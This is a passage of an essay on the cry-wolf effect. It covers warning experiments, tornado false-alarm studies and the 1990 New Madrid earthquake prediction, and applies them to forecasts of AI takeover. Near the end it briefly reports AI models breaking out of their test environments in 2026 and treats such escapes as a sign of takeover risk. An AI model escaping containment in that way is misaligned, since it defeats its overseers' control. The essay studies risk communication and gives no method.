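A hypothetical example shows how large the cry-wolf effect has to be before it matters. In 1,000 periods, a dangerous event happens 50 times. A sensitive warner catches 45 of the events and raises 225 false alarms, while a strict warner catches 35 and raises 35 false alarms. Each precaution causes a loss of 1 unit, and each event that hits unprotected people causes a loss of 30.

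If everyone obeys every warning, the sensitive warner's public takes 270 precautions and suffers five unprotected events, for a total loss of 270 + 150 = 420. The strict warner's public takes only 70 precautions but suffers 15 unprotected events, for a total loss of 70 + 450 = 520. The sensitive warner therefore does better, even though 83% of its warnings are false alarms, compared with 50% for the strict warner.

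Now suppose that only 40% of people still obey the sensitive warner, while 80% obey the strict one.

| | Sensitive warner | Strict warner |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions taken | 40% of 270 = 108 | 80% of 70 = 56 |
| Events with protection | 40% of 45 = 18 | 80% of 35 = 28 |
| Unprotected events | 32, costing 960 | 22, costing 660 |
| Total cost | 1,068 | 716 |

The strict warner now comes out well ahead. With no warnings, the 50 events would have caused losses of 1,500. At full compliance, the sensitive warner saves 1,080 of that and the strict warner saves 980, and both savings shrink in proportion to compliance. The sensitive warner therefore stays ahead as long as its compliance rate is at least 91% of the strict warner's. If 80% of people obey the strict warner, about 73% must obey the sensitive one. A rather small cry-wolf effect could therefore reverse the choice, since a drop of ten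 points would put the strict warner ahead, though a drop of five would not.

### The road-salting experiments

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, looked for the effect in a computer game. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 virtual nights they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most had a computerised aid that told them whether to salt. They could win a few real dollars by playing well.

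The experimenters varied the probability of freezing at which the aid began to recommend salt. Everyone played through the same nights, 18 of which were freezing, so an aid with a lower threshold produced more false alarms and one with a higher threshold missed more freezes. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports the full results for 354 students, including a group with no aid. The compliance score compares each group's choices with those of the students without an aid, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

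| Aid recommends salt from | False alarms / recommendations | FAR | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 / 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 / 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 / 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 / 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students whose aid gave the most false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions than those whose aid used the correct 20% threshold. The Society for Risk Analysis' press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes the experimenters as calling this the first evidence they knew of from a controlled experiment for a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. They described the effect as moderate and called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure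 to heed warnings.

Even that may overstate the loss of trust. The aid with the 10% threshold made 11 more recommendations than the aid with the correct threshold, all on nights when the chance of freezing was below 20% and salting was not worth the money. Students were right to ignore those recommendations, so some of the lower compliance could reflect good decisions rather than distrust. That would not explain why the students also rated the forecasts lower for trust.

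Students with the strictest aid, at the other end of the table, gave the highest trust ratings but followed its advice no more often than chance agreement would produce. That aid had missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and LeClerc suggests that the misses put people off. A survey that found high public trust in a cautious forecaster would therefore not show that people were prepared to act on its forecasts.

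Among students who received advice without a probability, reducing false alarms by raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But telling students the chance of freezing while keeping the threshold at 20% lowered the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991 and raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference was only marginally significant.

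False alarms also accounted for only a small part of the students' losses. Averaged over both kinds of advice, the expected cost was $1,056 a night with the 10% aid and $1,019 with the 20% aid, a difference of $37. Always following the 20% aid would have had an expected cost of $920 a night. Students with that aid therefore lost almost $100 a night by departing from its advice, even though its false alarm ratio was correct for the stakes.

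In an earlier version of the game, with a $6,000 penalty, the students played one block of nights with fairly accurate forecasts and another in which the typical error was twice as large. Those who began with the poor forecasts gave the better ones an average trust rating of 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 from those who saw the better ones first. They also made worse decisions when using the better forecasts. Boredom may explain some of the difference, since they were 60 nights further into the game by then, but LeClerc took it as a sign that lost trust is hard to regain.

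### Explaining a false alarm

LeClerc tested two explanations of why so many false alarms are reasonable, and neither raised trust or improved the quality of decisions compared with the advice alone. The test used the $6,000 version, where advice to salt was a false alarm almost 60% of the time and students, on average, gave up on the advice after three nights. Some students read the mathematics behind the recommendations, including the break-even probability of about 17%. Others read that salting on nights when it does not freeze is fine because the policy pays off in the long run, with an analogy to tossing a coin.

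In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) found a similar result with different students and a more abstract game. In each of 100 rounds, players chose whether to pay for protection against a possible loss of 100 tokens. The average probability of a loss was 50%, so when protection cost 75 tokens, the sensible choice without a forecast was not to pay. Forecasts mattered most in rounds where the probability was high enough to justify paying. In those rounds, players who received only a recommendation to pay did so 62% of the time, compared with 88% for players who saw only the probability and 82% for players who received both.

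Earlier wrong forecasts made players less likely to follow a forecast that went against the default. This happened even when players saw probabilities, but the effect was at least 50% stronger when they received only recommendations. Bolton and Katok suggest that a bare recommendation implies a certainty the forecaster does not have, so people feel more misled when it turns out wrong. In a follow-up, they told some players how the recommendations were calculated. The explanation slightly reduced the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly improve decisions.

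Both experiments explained the method in advance, whereas Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) studied explanations given after the alarm. Breznitz told volunteers that they would receive a strong electric shock at a set time and let them watch the clock. He then cancelled the shock and threatened them again, measuring their fear by heart rate and skin conductance. A cancelled threat weakened the fear response to the next one. Giving the volunteers new information about why he had cancelled the shock did not restore the threat's credibility. More credibility was lost when the new threat resembled the cancelled one and when the cancelled threat had been highly probable.

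Breznitz's result suggests that an AI forecaster who explains in 2030 that a bug in the model made the estimate too early may be right and still get little attention for the next estimate. The result does not cover conditions stated in advance, such as the AI Futures Project's proviso that nobody deliberately slows development by much. His finding about resemblance also suggests that a failed forecast of AI takeover would reduce trust in the next takeover forecast more than in a warning about stolen models.

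### How often an honest person should cry wolf

Forecasters can accept the distrust found in these experiments and adapt to it, or they can try to change it. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, argued for changing it in a 2026 post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is 100 times worse than answering a call, she wrote, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. The boy in the fable lied, but people now say "crying wolf" about anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. Grace thinks the shame has carried over to people who did nothing dishonest.

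Several people had asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She knew of no one who had and was tempted to simply say so, but she came to think that this denial would accept that even one unfulfilled warning is disgraceful. If researchers believe they have only one chance to raise an alarm, they will save it for a danger nobody could doubt, and by then it may be too late to do much.

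Grace does not want to excuse every alarmist. Someone who gives low-probability warnings can always say that the event was unlikely anyway, so she proposes keeping track records and scoring them. This is fairer than denouncing each miss, but it is slow. Suppose a forecaster issues 20 separate warnings at 5% each and none comes true. The chance of this was 36% if the forecaster's figures were right, and 82% if the true risk was 1% each time. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now put the probability that the forecaster was right at about 30%. Twenty false alarms in a row would therefore justify some loss of trust, but far less than the villagers showed after two or three.

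One reader replied to Grace that the boy and the villagers may have different cost-loss ratios. Suppose a wolf attack would be 100 times as bad for the boy as answering a call, but only ten times as bad for each villager. He should want help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, while they should come only when it is above 10%. If 5% of his warnings are true, a villager who answers 20 of them makes 20 trips to prevent one attack, which would have been only as bad for that villager as ten trips. The villagers will sensibly stop coming, and then nobody will help when there is a wolf.

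In this version the villagers are rational, so teaching them probability will not help. The shepherd would have to compensate them, make answering easier, or persuade them that they have more to lose than they think. AI warnings easily produce the same conflict. A researcher who counts the deaths of future generations as a loss and a company that counts only its own survival and profits may agree that the chance of a takeover is 5% and still disagree about almost any expensive precaution. If the company then ignores a string of warnings, its behavior will look to outsiders like the cry-wolf effect, although no one's trust in the forecasts has changed.

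Grace's figure of 99 also depends on the response always preventing the attack. If the villagers drive off the wolf only one time in four, they should put up with only about 24 false alarms, for the same reason that the threshold is higher for an imperfect precaution.

### From icy roads to a one-off catastrophe

In the road-salting experiment, it froze on 18 of the 60 nights, so even the students with the highest false alarm ratio saw 18 warnings come true. Nobody has seen a warning of AI takeover come true, and if one does, people may have no chance to trust the forecaster more next time. Until then, every such warning whose date has passed will count as a false alarm, which makes the ratio 100%. The experiment compared ratios between 53% and 68%, and it would be rash to extend its results that far.

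How people learn about a risk also affects how they respond to it. LeClerc reviews earlier research in which people gave too much weight to a small probability when they read a description of a single gamble, and too little when they had lived through many rounds in which the event rarely happened. People might therefore overreact to a first warning about AI and underreact to a tenth. The road-salting game is more like the later warnings than the first, but people who have lived through several missed forecast dates will have experienced very few rounds, spread over years.

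False alarms seem to lower trust even when the danger is real, though some people may tolerate many more of them when their lives are at stake. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found more deaths and injuries per tornado in parts of the United States with higher false alarm ratios. Roulston and Smith also point to research on insurance, where people are often unwilling to protect themselves against improbable disasters. Under the cost-loss rule, a larger potential loss justifies more patience with false alarms, but guarding against it often costs more. An unnecessary pause on AI could cost companies billions and delay useful medicines, whereas a student loses almost nothing by salting a virtual road unnecessarily.

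Stating a probability was the most successful remedy in the laboratory, but it worked least well for unlikely events. In the $6,000 game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, yet students who saw the probability salted less often on those nights than students who did not, apparently because they thought the number was low enough to take the risk. Adding a recommendation to the probability reduced errors overall, but students still failed to salt on more than half of those nights. Most warnings about catastrophe that deserve action have probabilities at least as low as these. Stating a probability might therefore protect a forecaster's reputation if the predicted date passes without the event, but still fail to persuade people to act beforehand.

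The students also decided alone, whereas governments and companies watch one another. Roulston and Smith note that a household's decision to evacuate may depend on what its neighbours do, so a crowd's compliance is not simply the average of its members' private opinions. If one large AI company stopped taking warnings seriously, its competitors might follow for fear of falling behind, even if their own trust in the forecasts had not changed. An experiment with separate players cannot detect that kind of collapse, or the opposite case, in which a few determined companies or governments keep the others taking warnings seriously.

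The difference that matters most for safety measures may be that the students had to choose again every night, while a law stays in force until it is repealed or expires. In Bolton and Katok's game, earlier wrong forecasts made people less willing to follow a forecast that went against the choice they would have made without one, but no less willing to follow a forecast that agreed with it. The comparison with legislation is loose, because the default in the game was the better bet on average, not a rule already in force. If it holds, missed dates would do more damage to proposals for new restrictions than to security rules that companies already follow. A pause that a parliament had to renew every year would be as vulnerable to missed dates as the students' nightly decision to buy salt was to false alarms.

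## Field evidence from tornado and hurricane warnings

Tornado warnings in the United States let researchers look for the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, among people protecting their own lives rather than a virtual road. When a tornado seems imminent, a local National Weather Service office issues a warning for a particular area and time, and advises people there to take shelter at once. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the national false alarm ratio (FAR) at 74% over five years. The ratio varies by county, so researchers can check whether people respond less where it is higher.

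The share of warnings that come true for any one household is smaller than the official ratio, which counts a tornado anywhere in the warned area as a hit. Suppose a quarter of warnings are hits and each tornado damages 1% of the warned area. Then the chance that a tornado strikes a given house during a warning is 1 in 400. A family that shelters for half an hour every time will spend, on average, 200 hours in shelter for each direct hit. That time is worth spending if it saves their lives, but most families will never have a tornado hit their home during a warning.

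Until October 2007, each tornado warning covered a whole county, including many people at a safe distance from the storm. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under these warnings between 1996 and 2004, at an annual cost of $2.7 billion. The National Weather Service then began to warn smaller areas drawn around each storm, which was expected to cut the warned area by 70–75%. Smaller warning areas spare many people an unnecessary trip to shelter without requiring forecasters to be more certain of a tornado before they warn.

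### Local false alarm ratios and casualties

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with higher and lower false alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between areas). The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. The national ratio fell during those years, and they estimate that this reduced deaths by 4–11%.

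They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had about equally large effects on casualties, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by warning more readily or more sparingly. In the earlier example of the sensitive and the strict warner, US forecasters would be near the point where the two do equally well.

Since 2012 the service has moved towards the strict warner. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, note that the false alarm ratio has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes that forecasters warn about and how far ahead they warn. Together, these changes should have made little difference to the number of deaths if Simmons and Sutter are right, but have probably increased deaths if false alarms do no harm.

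Casualty figures are only indirect evidence about trust, because they do not record what anyone did when they heard the warning. Researchers have to learn that by asking people.

### Protective action after 17 weather events

Trainor and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 US counties between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning. People greatly underestimated how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% chose 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. With other factors controlled for, a county's actual ratio did not significantly predict its residents' ratings, but people who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer.

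The actual false alarm ratio still predicted what people did. By the study's estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would act at the higher ratio. The same increase went with about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. Other influences mattered at least as much. Having no family emergency plan reduced the odds of acting by about as much as a 38-point increase in the ratio.

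Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, and they urged readers to treat it with significant caution. One good reason is that the 804 people lived in 17 counties, so the analysis compares only 17 false alarm ratios. The analysis also leaves out storm strength. If the counties with the most false alarms had the weakest storms, their residents would have sheltered less for that reason alone.

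It is also unclear how a ratio that people do not notice could change their behaviour. They may become slower to respond without keeping count, the way people get used to a noise. The ratio might also be correlated with some other difference between the counties that affects how people respond.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) offers an explanation based on trust. As *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, a higher false alarm ratio leads people to perceive more false alarms, which lowers their trust in the Weather Service and so makes them less willing to respond to a hypothetical future warning. Trainor's survey did not confirm the first of these steps. Ripberger and colleagues also found that missed events reduced trust, so a forecaster cannot protect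 public trust simply by warning less. Misses also seemed to put students off in the road-salting experiment.

### Surveys that found no effect

Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016, and kept 4,049 responses after removing unreliable ones. On average, participants estimated that 39% of local warnings were false alarms. The true average for their counties was about 88%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where no warning in five years had come true. The correlation between the actual and perceived ratios was almost exactly zero.

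A county's actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning either. A survey that is too small or too noisy can miss a real effect. The 95% ranges below, calculated from the published standard errors, show how large an effect these data could have missed for a county ratio ten points higher.

| Survey | Change in the odds of taking protective action |
|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 29% lower to 6% lower |
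| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | 3% lower to 15% higher |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | 6% lower to 13% higher |

As reported, the two studies contradict each other, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. But Trainor's range would be considerably wider if the analysis accounted for having only 17 counties. A wider range may be the simplest way to reconcile the results, and it would favour a small effect or none.

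Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to have acted, which they called puzzling. An earlier survey of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found the opposite. Perhaps people who go to the shelter every time have more reason to remember the false alarms. If so, acting on warnings makes false alarms seem more common, and the result is not evidence that false alarms encourage people to act.

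When the researchers asked participants how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess it. Participants also expected to feel relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. These answers are encouraging but may be biased, since people like to describe themselves as sensible. Among those who had not acted during a past tornado, 868 said one reason was that previous experience indicated they were not in danger, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. False alarms are one likely source of that experience, so some of these participants may have been describing a cry-wolf effect.

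Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a tornado warning to issue it. Older research on hurricanes is consistent with this advice. Trainor and colleagues list Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998), on repeated hurricane evacuation orders, among several studies in which false alarms did not significantly affect people's decisions to protect themselves in later disasters. Hurricanes are a harder test than tornadoes of whether people keep heeding warnings after false alarms, because leaving home disrupts a family's life far more than spending half an hour in a hallway. They are also an easier test in one respect, because a hurricane takes days to arrive and people can follow its path and judge the danger for themselves.

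### People with nowhere to shelter

Someone who believes a warning may still fail to act on it. Demuth and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in southern Georgia on 22 January 2017. The Weather Service had issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the region that day, so residents had many chances to tire of them. All but one of the survivors interviewed had taken the danger seriously. They followed forecasts on their phones, got dressed in the middle of the night, called relatives, or drove to a sturdier house.

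Many of them had no safe place to go. Eleven of the 16 deaths occurred in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. One couple sat out the tornado in a closet. The only better place the wife could think of was a Walmart some distance away.

The exception was a man the researchers call Frank, who stayed in his recliner while his wife sheltered in the hallway. He ignored the warning because he had received many before and the tornadoes "have always gone around us". The tornado killed his next-door neighbour, and Frank said he would listen next time.

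Interviews with 23 people cannot show how common Frank's attitude is, and survivors are a biased sample because people who ignored the warning may have been more likely to die. But the interviews reveal a problem with using casualties to measure trust. If areas with more false alarms also have less solid housing, and the statistical model does not fully account for this, more people will die there even if everyone believes every warning. Demuth and colleagues recommend building more shelters, improving housing, and telling people where they can go. These measures could save more lives than a lower false alarm ratio, even though they would not make forecasters more credible.

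### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Deaths depend on buildings and luck as well as on warnings. Reports of past behaviour depend on memory and on what counts as acting; Lim's question, for example, included collecting supplies. Stated intentions give the highest response rates. *Measuring Tornado Warning Reception, Comprehension, and Response in the United States* (Ripberger, Krocak and colleagues, 2019) reports that 75–90% of people usually say they will act on the next warning, but after real warnings the share who say they did has ranged from 43% to 79%.

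Both ends of that second range come from one study of three warnings in Oklahoma City. A city's long-run false alarm ratio hardly changes between one warning and the next, so it cannot explain most of the 36-point gap. The storm, the time of day and the people who happened to answer the survey must account for nearly all of it. It is not surprising, then, that studies of different storms disagree about the effect of false alarm ratios.

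The samples differ too. Only 11% of the households in Trainor's sample completed an interview. The researchers used landlines and called each number at most four times to reach people while their memories were fresh, and they ended up with too many women and people over 65. Lim's participants came from a commercial online panel and were recalling events that could be much older. Simmons and Sutter's data end three years before the Weather Service stopped warning whole counties. County-wide warnings reached more people who were nowhere near the storm, so false alarms may have done more harm in those years than they do now.

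On this evidence, false alarms probably make some people less likely to protect themselves, but the effect is modest and other influences can easily hide it. A high proportion of warnings in the United States are false alarms, yet in the surveys that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed, at least four in ten people still acted on warnings.

### The number of warnings

*Warning fatigue* means that people pay less attention or respond less because they have received many warnings, false or not. It is hard to separate from the cry-wolf effect when three quarters of warnings are false alarms, because places with many warnings have usually had many false ones. Lim and colleagues tested for warning fatigue separately and found that the number of warnings a county had received did not predict whether people acted.

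In a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma, *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields (2025) also concluded that fears of over-warning lack support. In an online experiment, 347 people from the Midwest and the South each saw three imaginary warnings. Their intention to take immediate action fell from 4.30 out of 5 for the first warning to 3.30 for the third. Everyone saw the warnings in the same order, with their own location first near the start of the tornado's expected path, then in the middle and finally at the far end. They therefore had good reason to worry less about the third warning, so the drop isn't clear evidence of fatigue.

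Fields reports that people with more warning fatigue trusted forecasters more, a surprising finding that may result from a scoring problem. The only question on trust asked people whether they begin to trust forecasters less when warnings repeatedly fail, so agreeing meant losing trust. Fields mentions reversing the scores of two other negatively worded questions but not of this one. If its scores were not reversed, the finding means that people with more fatigue trusted forecasters less, as one would expect. People with more fatigue also thought the imaginary tornado was less likely to reach them. Few participants were very tired of warnings to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about severe fatigue.

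The thesis is more informative about how to present a warning. Half of the participants saw the usual solid red area, and the other half saw a map coloured by the probability of a tornado at each point. The probability map made people near the tornado think it more likely to reach them (6.50 against 5.58 on a seven-point scale) and people at the far end think it less likely (3.50 against 4.70). Averaged over the three locations, the probability map weakened intentions to act, but this is partly because it showed a lower risk at the far end.

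In two experiments reported in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024) found that people understood warnings better and trusted them more when the warnings stated the probability than when they only outlined the area, although colour-coding caused several misunderstandings. Earlier laboratory research on icy roads also found that numbers helped.

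### Justified false alarms and near misses

Trainor and colleagues also asked people what a false alarm is. The largest group, 41%, described a warning that was reasonable when forecasters issued it but did not come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning with no good basis, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% described a siren test or a malfunction. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm, because every tornado warning deserves attention.

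All of these count equally in the official ratio, but a *justified false alarm*, where the forecaster made a good decision with the information available, plausibly does less damage to trust than an unjustified one. Warning the public after seeing strong rotation on the radar is justified, even if no tornado follows, while pressing the wrong button is not. Trainor's data do not confirm that this difference affects behaviour, since how people defined "false alarm" did not significantly predict whether they took protective action. However, the survey asked what the phrase meant, not how people had reacted to each kind of alarm.

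A string of false alarms can destroy trust. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, evacuation sirens went off repeatedly when there was no emergency. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, even though waiting was probably the wrong decision. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, and nobody joined him.

A *near miss* is an event that falls just outside the terms of a warning, such as a tornado that passes slightly outside the warned area or touches down a few minutes too late. Official statistics count the warning as a false alarm. *False Alarms and Close Calls* (Barnes and colleagues, 2007) objected that sorting warnings only into hits and false alarms gives forecasters no credit for near misses, and proposed a scale with close calls in between. On such a scale, a forecaster whose warning was off by two miles would score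 much better than one who issued a warning on a clear day.

People can draw opposite lessons from a near miss. A family that sees a wrecked street two miles away may take the next warning more seriously, but Frank had seen tornadoes go around his home and concluded that they always would. Most hurricane false alarms are highly visible near misses, because the storm is real and hits somebody else. This could be one reason false alarms had so little effect on later evacuations.

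Some disaster agencies use "near miss" differently. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on warnings, applies it to an event that came without a warning and could have caused harm but did not. The note says the public needs to know the reasons for both false alarms and near misses. The laboratory results on explanations were discouraging, but those explanations concerned a general policy or a cancelled threat. A forecaster who can point to a destroyed barn in the next county can justify a warning much more easily.

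### From tornado warnings to AI warnings

Tornado forecasters benefit because hardly anyone tracks their false alarms. The Weather Service does not announce them, and people in the Southeast thought their local false alarm ratio was less than half of what it was. AI forecasters cannot expect the same, because critics know exactly when to check a forecast that names a year. The public will probably overestimate the number of missed dates, since many people will count a year used in a scenario, or someone else's statement that something "could" happen, as a failed prediction.

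Tornadoes are also familiar, so when a warning fails in Alabama, residents may doubt the forecaster, but they do not begin to doubt that tornadoes exist. If the official in the earlier example had been thinking about tornadoes, the probability of "never" would have started at zero. A missed date for an AI takeover raises doubts about both the forecaster and the danger itself. The field studies therefore show how people treat an unreliable warning of a danger they already accept, and many AI policymakers do not accept that a takeover is possible.

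How quickly a forecast is settled also matters. A tornado warning is usually settled within the hour, with little disruption, and people feel relieved. The next real tornado can then restore some of the lost trust, as it did with Frank. A forecast of AI takeover by 2029 takes years to settle, and a company that paused its research in the meantime would have suffered losses by the time the date passed. Hurricane evacuations are more like a pause because they are expensive, but the people who leave are protecting themselves, whereas most of the benefit of a company's pause would go to others.

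The evidence applies best to warnings about AI misuse and security, where the danger is familiar and the outcome is known fairly soon. A warning that criminals will use a new model to break into hospital networks within six months resembles a tornado warning in most important ways. If such warnings are frequent and often wrong, the tornado studies give some reason to expect hospitals to keep responding, particularly if the warning specifies which systems are at risk. Narrowing the warned area made tornado warnings less burdensome to follow without making forecasters more cautious, and naming the vulnerable software would do the same for warnings to hospitals.

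The distinction between justified and unjustified false alarms is the most useful idea for takeover forecasters to borrow from weather warnings, though its effect on behaviour is unproven. Forecasters can write down beforehand what they would expect to see if the danger were real but slower than they thought. That list could reasonably include incidents like the models breaking out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. If 2029 ends without a takeover but with a series of increasingly serious escapes, the forecast will look like a justified false alarm, similar to a warning about a storm that passed close by. If there are no such incidents, and nobody has done much to prevent them, critics will be entitled to say that there was never any sign of the danger.

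Demuth's interviews suggest that AI warnings may also get little response for a reason unrelated to false alarms. A legislator who hears that AI systems may take control within three years, but receives no proposal that looks workable, is in much the same position as the couple in the closet. The legislator may do nothing for lack of a bill to vote for, and observers may mistake this for complacency and respond with a more frightening forecast.

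## Past safety measures whose forecast failed

Governments, companies and households have often adopted safety measures because of a forecast, then had to decide whether to keep them when the forecast failed. That decision hardly arose with the year 2000 problem, because programmers had finished most of the repairs before 1 January 2000. It did arise with the measures below, which needed continuing money or effort.

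### Iben Browning's earthquake

In the winter of 1811–12, three very large earthquakes struck the area around New Madrid, Missouri. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, predicted a 50% chance of another earthquake there, of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5, within two days of 2–3 December 1990, when tidal forces in the Earth's crust would peak. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) traces how the prediction spread. Nearly all seismologists rejected it, but many kept quiet at first, hoping it would be forgotten. By the time a federal panel denounced it, most people in the region had heard the date.

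Browning's figure was far too high. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *The State of Earthquake Coverage* (2015) quotes a US Geological Survey (USGS) estimate of a 25–40% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6 in the area over 50 years. Spread evenly, that is about a 1 in 10,000 chance in any five-day period.

People prepared anyway. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their policies, and State Farm alone was receiving about 2,000 applications a day in the state. The National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas held drills, and more than 1,000 firefighters, police officers and medical staff took part in a mock disaster in St. Louis. Many schools closed on 3 December, and a surprising number announced their closures after the federal panel had rejected the prediction. Some depended on attendance for state funding and expected many parents to keep children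 at home, so they had a financial reason to close even if they didn't believe the forecast.

Some officials saw the prediction as an opportunity, including the public safety director of Sikeston, a town near New Madrid, who said in 1990 that even if Browning was wrong he was doing "a great service for emergency preparedness, because people are finally listening" (KCUR, 2025). Most agencies handed out safety guides that did not mention the scientific objections, and Spence and colleagues think this omission made the prediction seem more credible. Memphis State University included a rebuttal with its material, and Spence and colleagues report a subjective impression that people around Memphis were calmer.

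According to Education Week (1990), Arkansas's education department also told school districts that there was no reason to expect tidal forces to trigger an earthquake on 3 December, but that schools near the fault should still develop a safety programme. This advice did not depend on the forecast, so the forecast's failure could do it little harm.

No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more happened anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December. State Farm's applications fell to about 50 a day. David Stewart, the only person with relevant scientific credentials who had supported taking Browning seriously, resigned as director of a university earthquake centre. Browning had given his prediction a margin of two days. Ten years later the coordinator of another local education centre defended it by saying that it "could be plus or minus a decade", as Southeast Missourian's *The Iben Browning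 prediction* (2000) reported.

### What lasted in New Madrid

The sociologist John Farley surveyed residents of the region four times between October 1990 and May 1993. In the first survey, 51% of the 582 respondents rated an earthquake within 10 to 15 years as "very likely". Only 34.6% still did so in February 1991, according to Southeast Missourian's *Quake, rattle and roll* (1998). In May 1993, fewer than 11% of people surveyed in the St. Louis area were very concerned about the risk, compared with 20% in Cape Girardeau and about a quarter in Sikeston, both closer to the fault.

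This may not be a cry-wolf effect. Five days without the predicted earthquake are almost no evidence about the next 15 years, so people who had ignored Browning had no reason to change their minds. People who had believed him did have good reason to, because they had expected much of the risk to fall in that one week. Farley's surveys also began only six weeks before the date, at the height of the excitement, so the later figures may simply be a return to normal.

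Households let their earthquake preparations lapse. In 1998 the emergency manager for Cape Girardeau County said residents had stopped storing food and many had let their earthquake kits deteriorate. In 2021 nobody in a New Madrid focus group had earthquake supplies at home, though several had put some together for Browning's date, according to the Standard Democrat's *Southeast Missourians offer their views on earthquakes, preparedness, insurance*. A kit is cheap, but its water needs replacing about every six months, and nobody checks that this is done. Measures that needed no upkeep lasted in at least one house. In 2000 a retired school principal in Cape Girardeau still had braces on his water heater and Velcro on his picture frames, though he also, unusually, had a full emergency kit.

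By contrast, more than 60% of homes in the six counties around New Madrid still had earthquake insurance in 2000, ten years after the missed date. A local insurance agent said most lenders in the area required it for a home loan, which may explain much of this. By 2014 the share had dropped to 20%, premiums had risen by nearly 500%, and several insurers had stopped selling cover there. The drop after 2000 came much too late for disappointment with Browning to be a plausible cause, and the changes in price and supply explain it much better. Because the figures start in 2000, they don't show how many of the policies bought in 1990 lapsed straight away.

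The scare may have made insurance worse. The same agent said it led companies to calculate how much they could lose, and that they then raised the usual deductible (the share of a loss that the homeowner pays) from about 5% to about 10%, or 15% for brick houses. By 2015, companies with more than 40% of the market required deductibles of 20% or more.

Public measures lasted longer. A 1990 Missouri law requires schools in the danger zone to have a disaster plan and hold an earthquake exercise at least twice a year. The state's emergency agency still lists it among the *Missouri Revised Statutes*. The officials who complained in 1998 about household kits also said cities, counties and government agencies were better prepared than they had been eight years earlier. By 2000, the town of New Madrid had set aside $2 million to start rebuilding after an earthquake.

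It is unclear how much of this Browning caused. *The Law and Policy of Earthquake Hazard in the Central United States* (Ginsburg and Stark, 2002) calls his prediction the largest single boost to awareness in the Midwest, but the school law does not mention him, and the Loma Prieta earthquake in California had killed 62 people in October 1989. The neighbouring states also ended up with very different laws after the same scare. Missouri and Arkansas adopted fairly strict rules on the design of larger or public buildings, Tennessee did less, and Illinois still had only minimal legislation in 2002. The main regional body, the federally funded Central United States Earthquake Consortium (CUSEC), was founded in 1983, before the false alarm, so it could use the publicity without needing it to last. CUSEC's *History and Milestones* gives Browning one line under 1990 and records a drill in 2011 with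 more than three million participants.

### Parkfield, due by 1993

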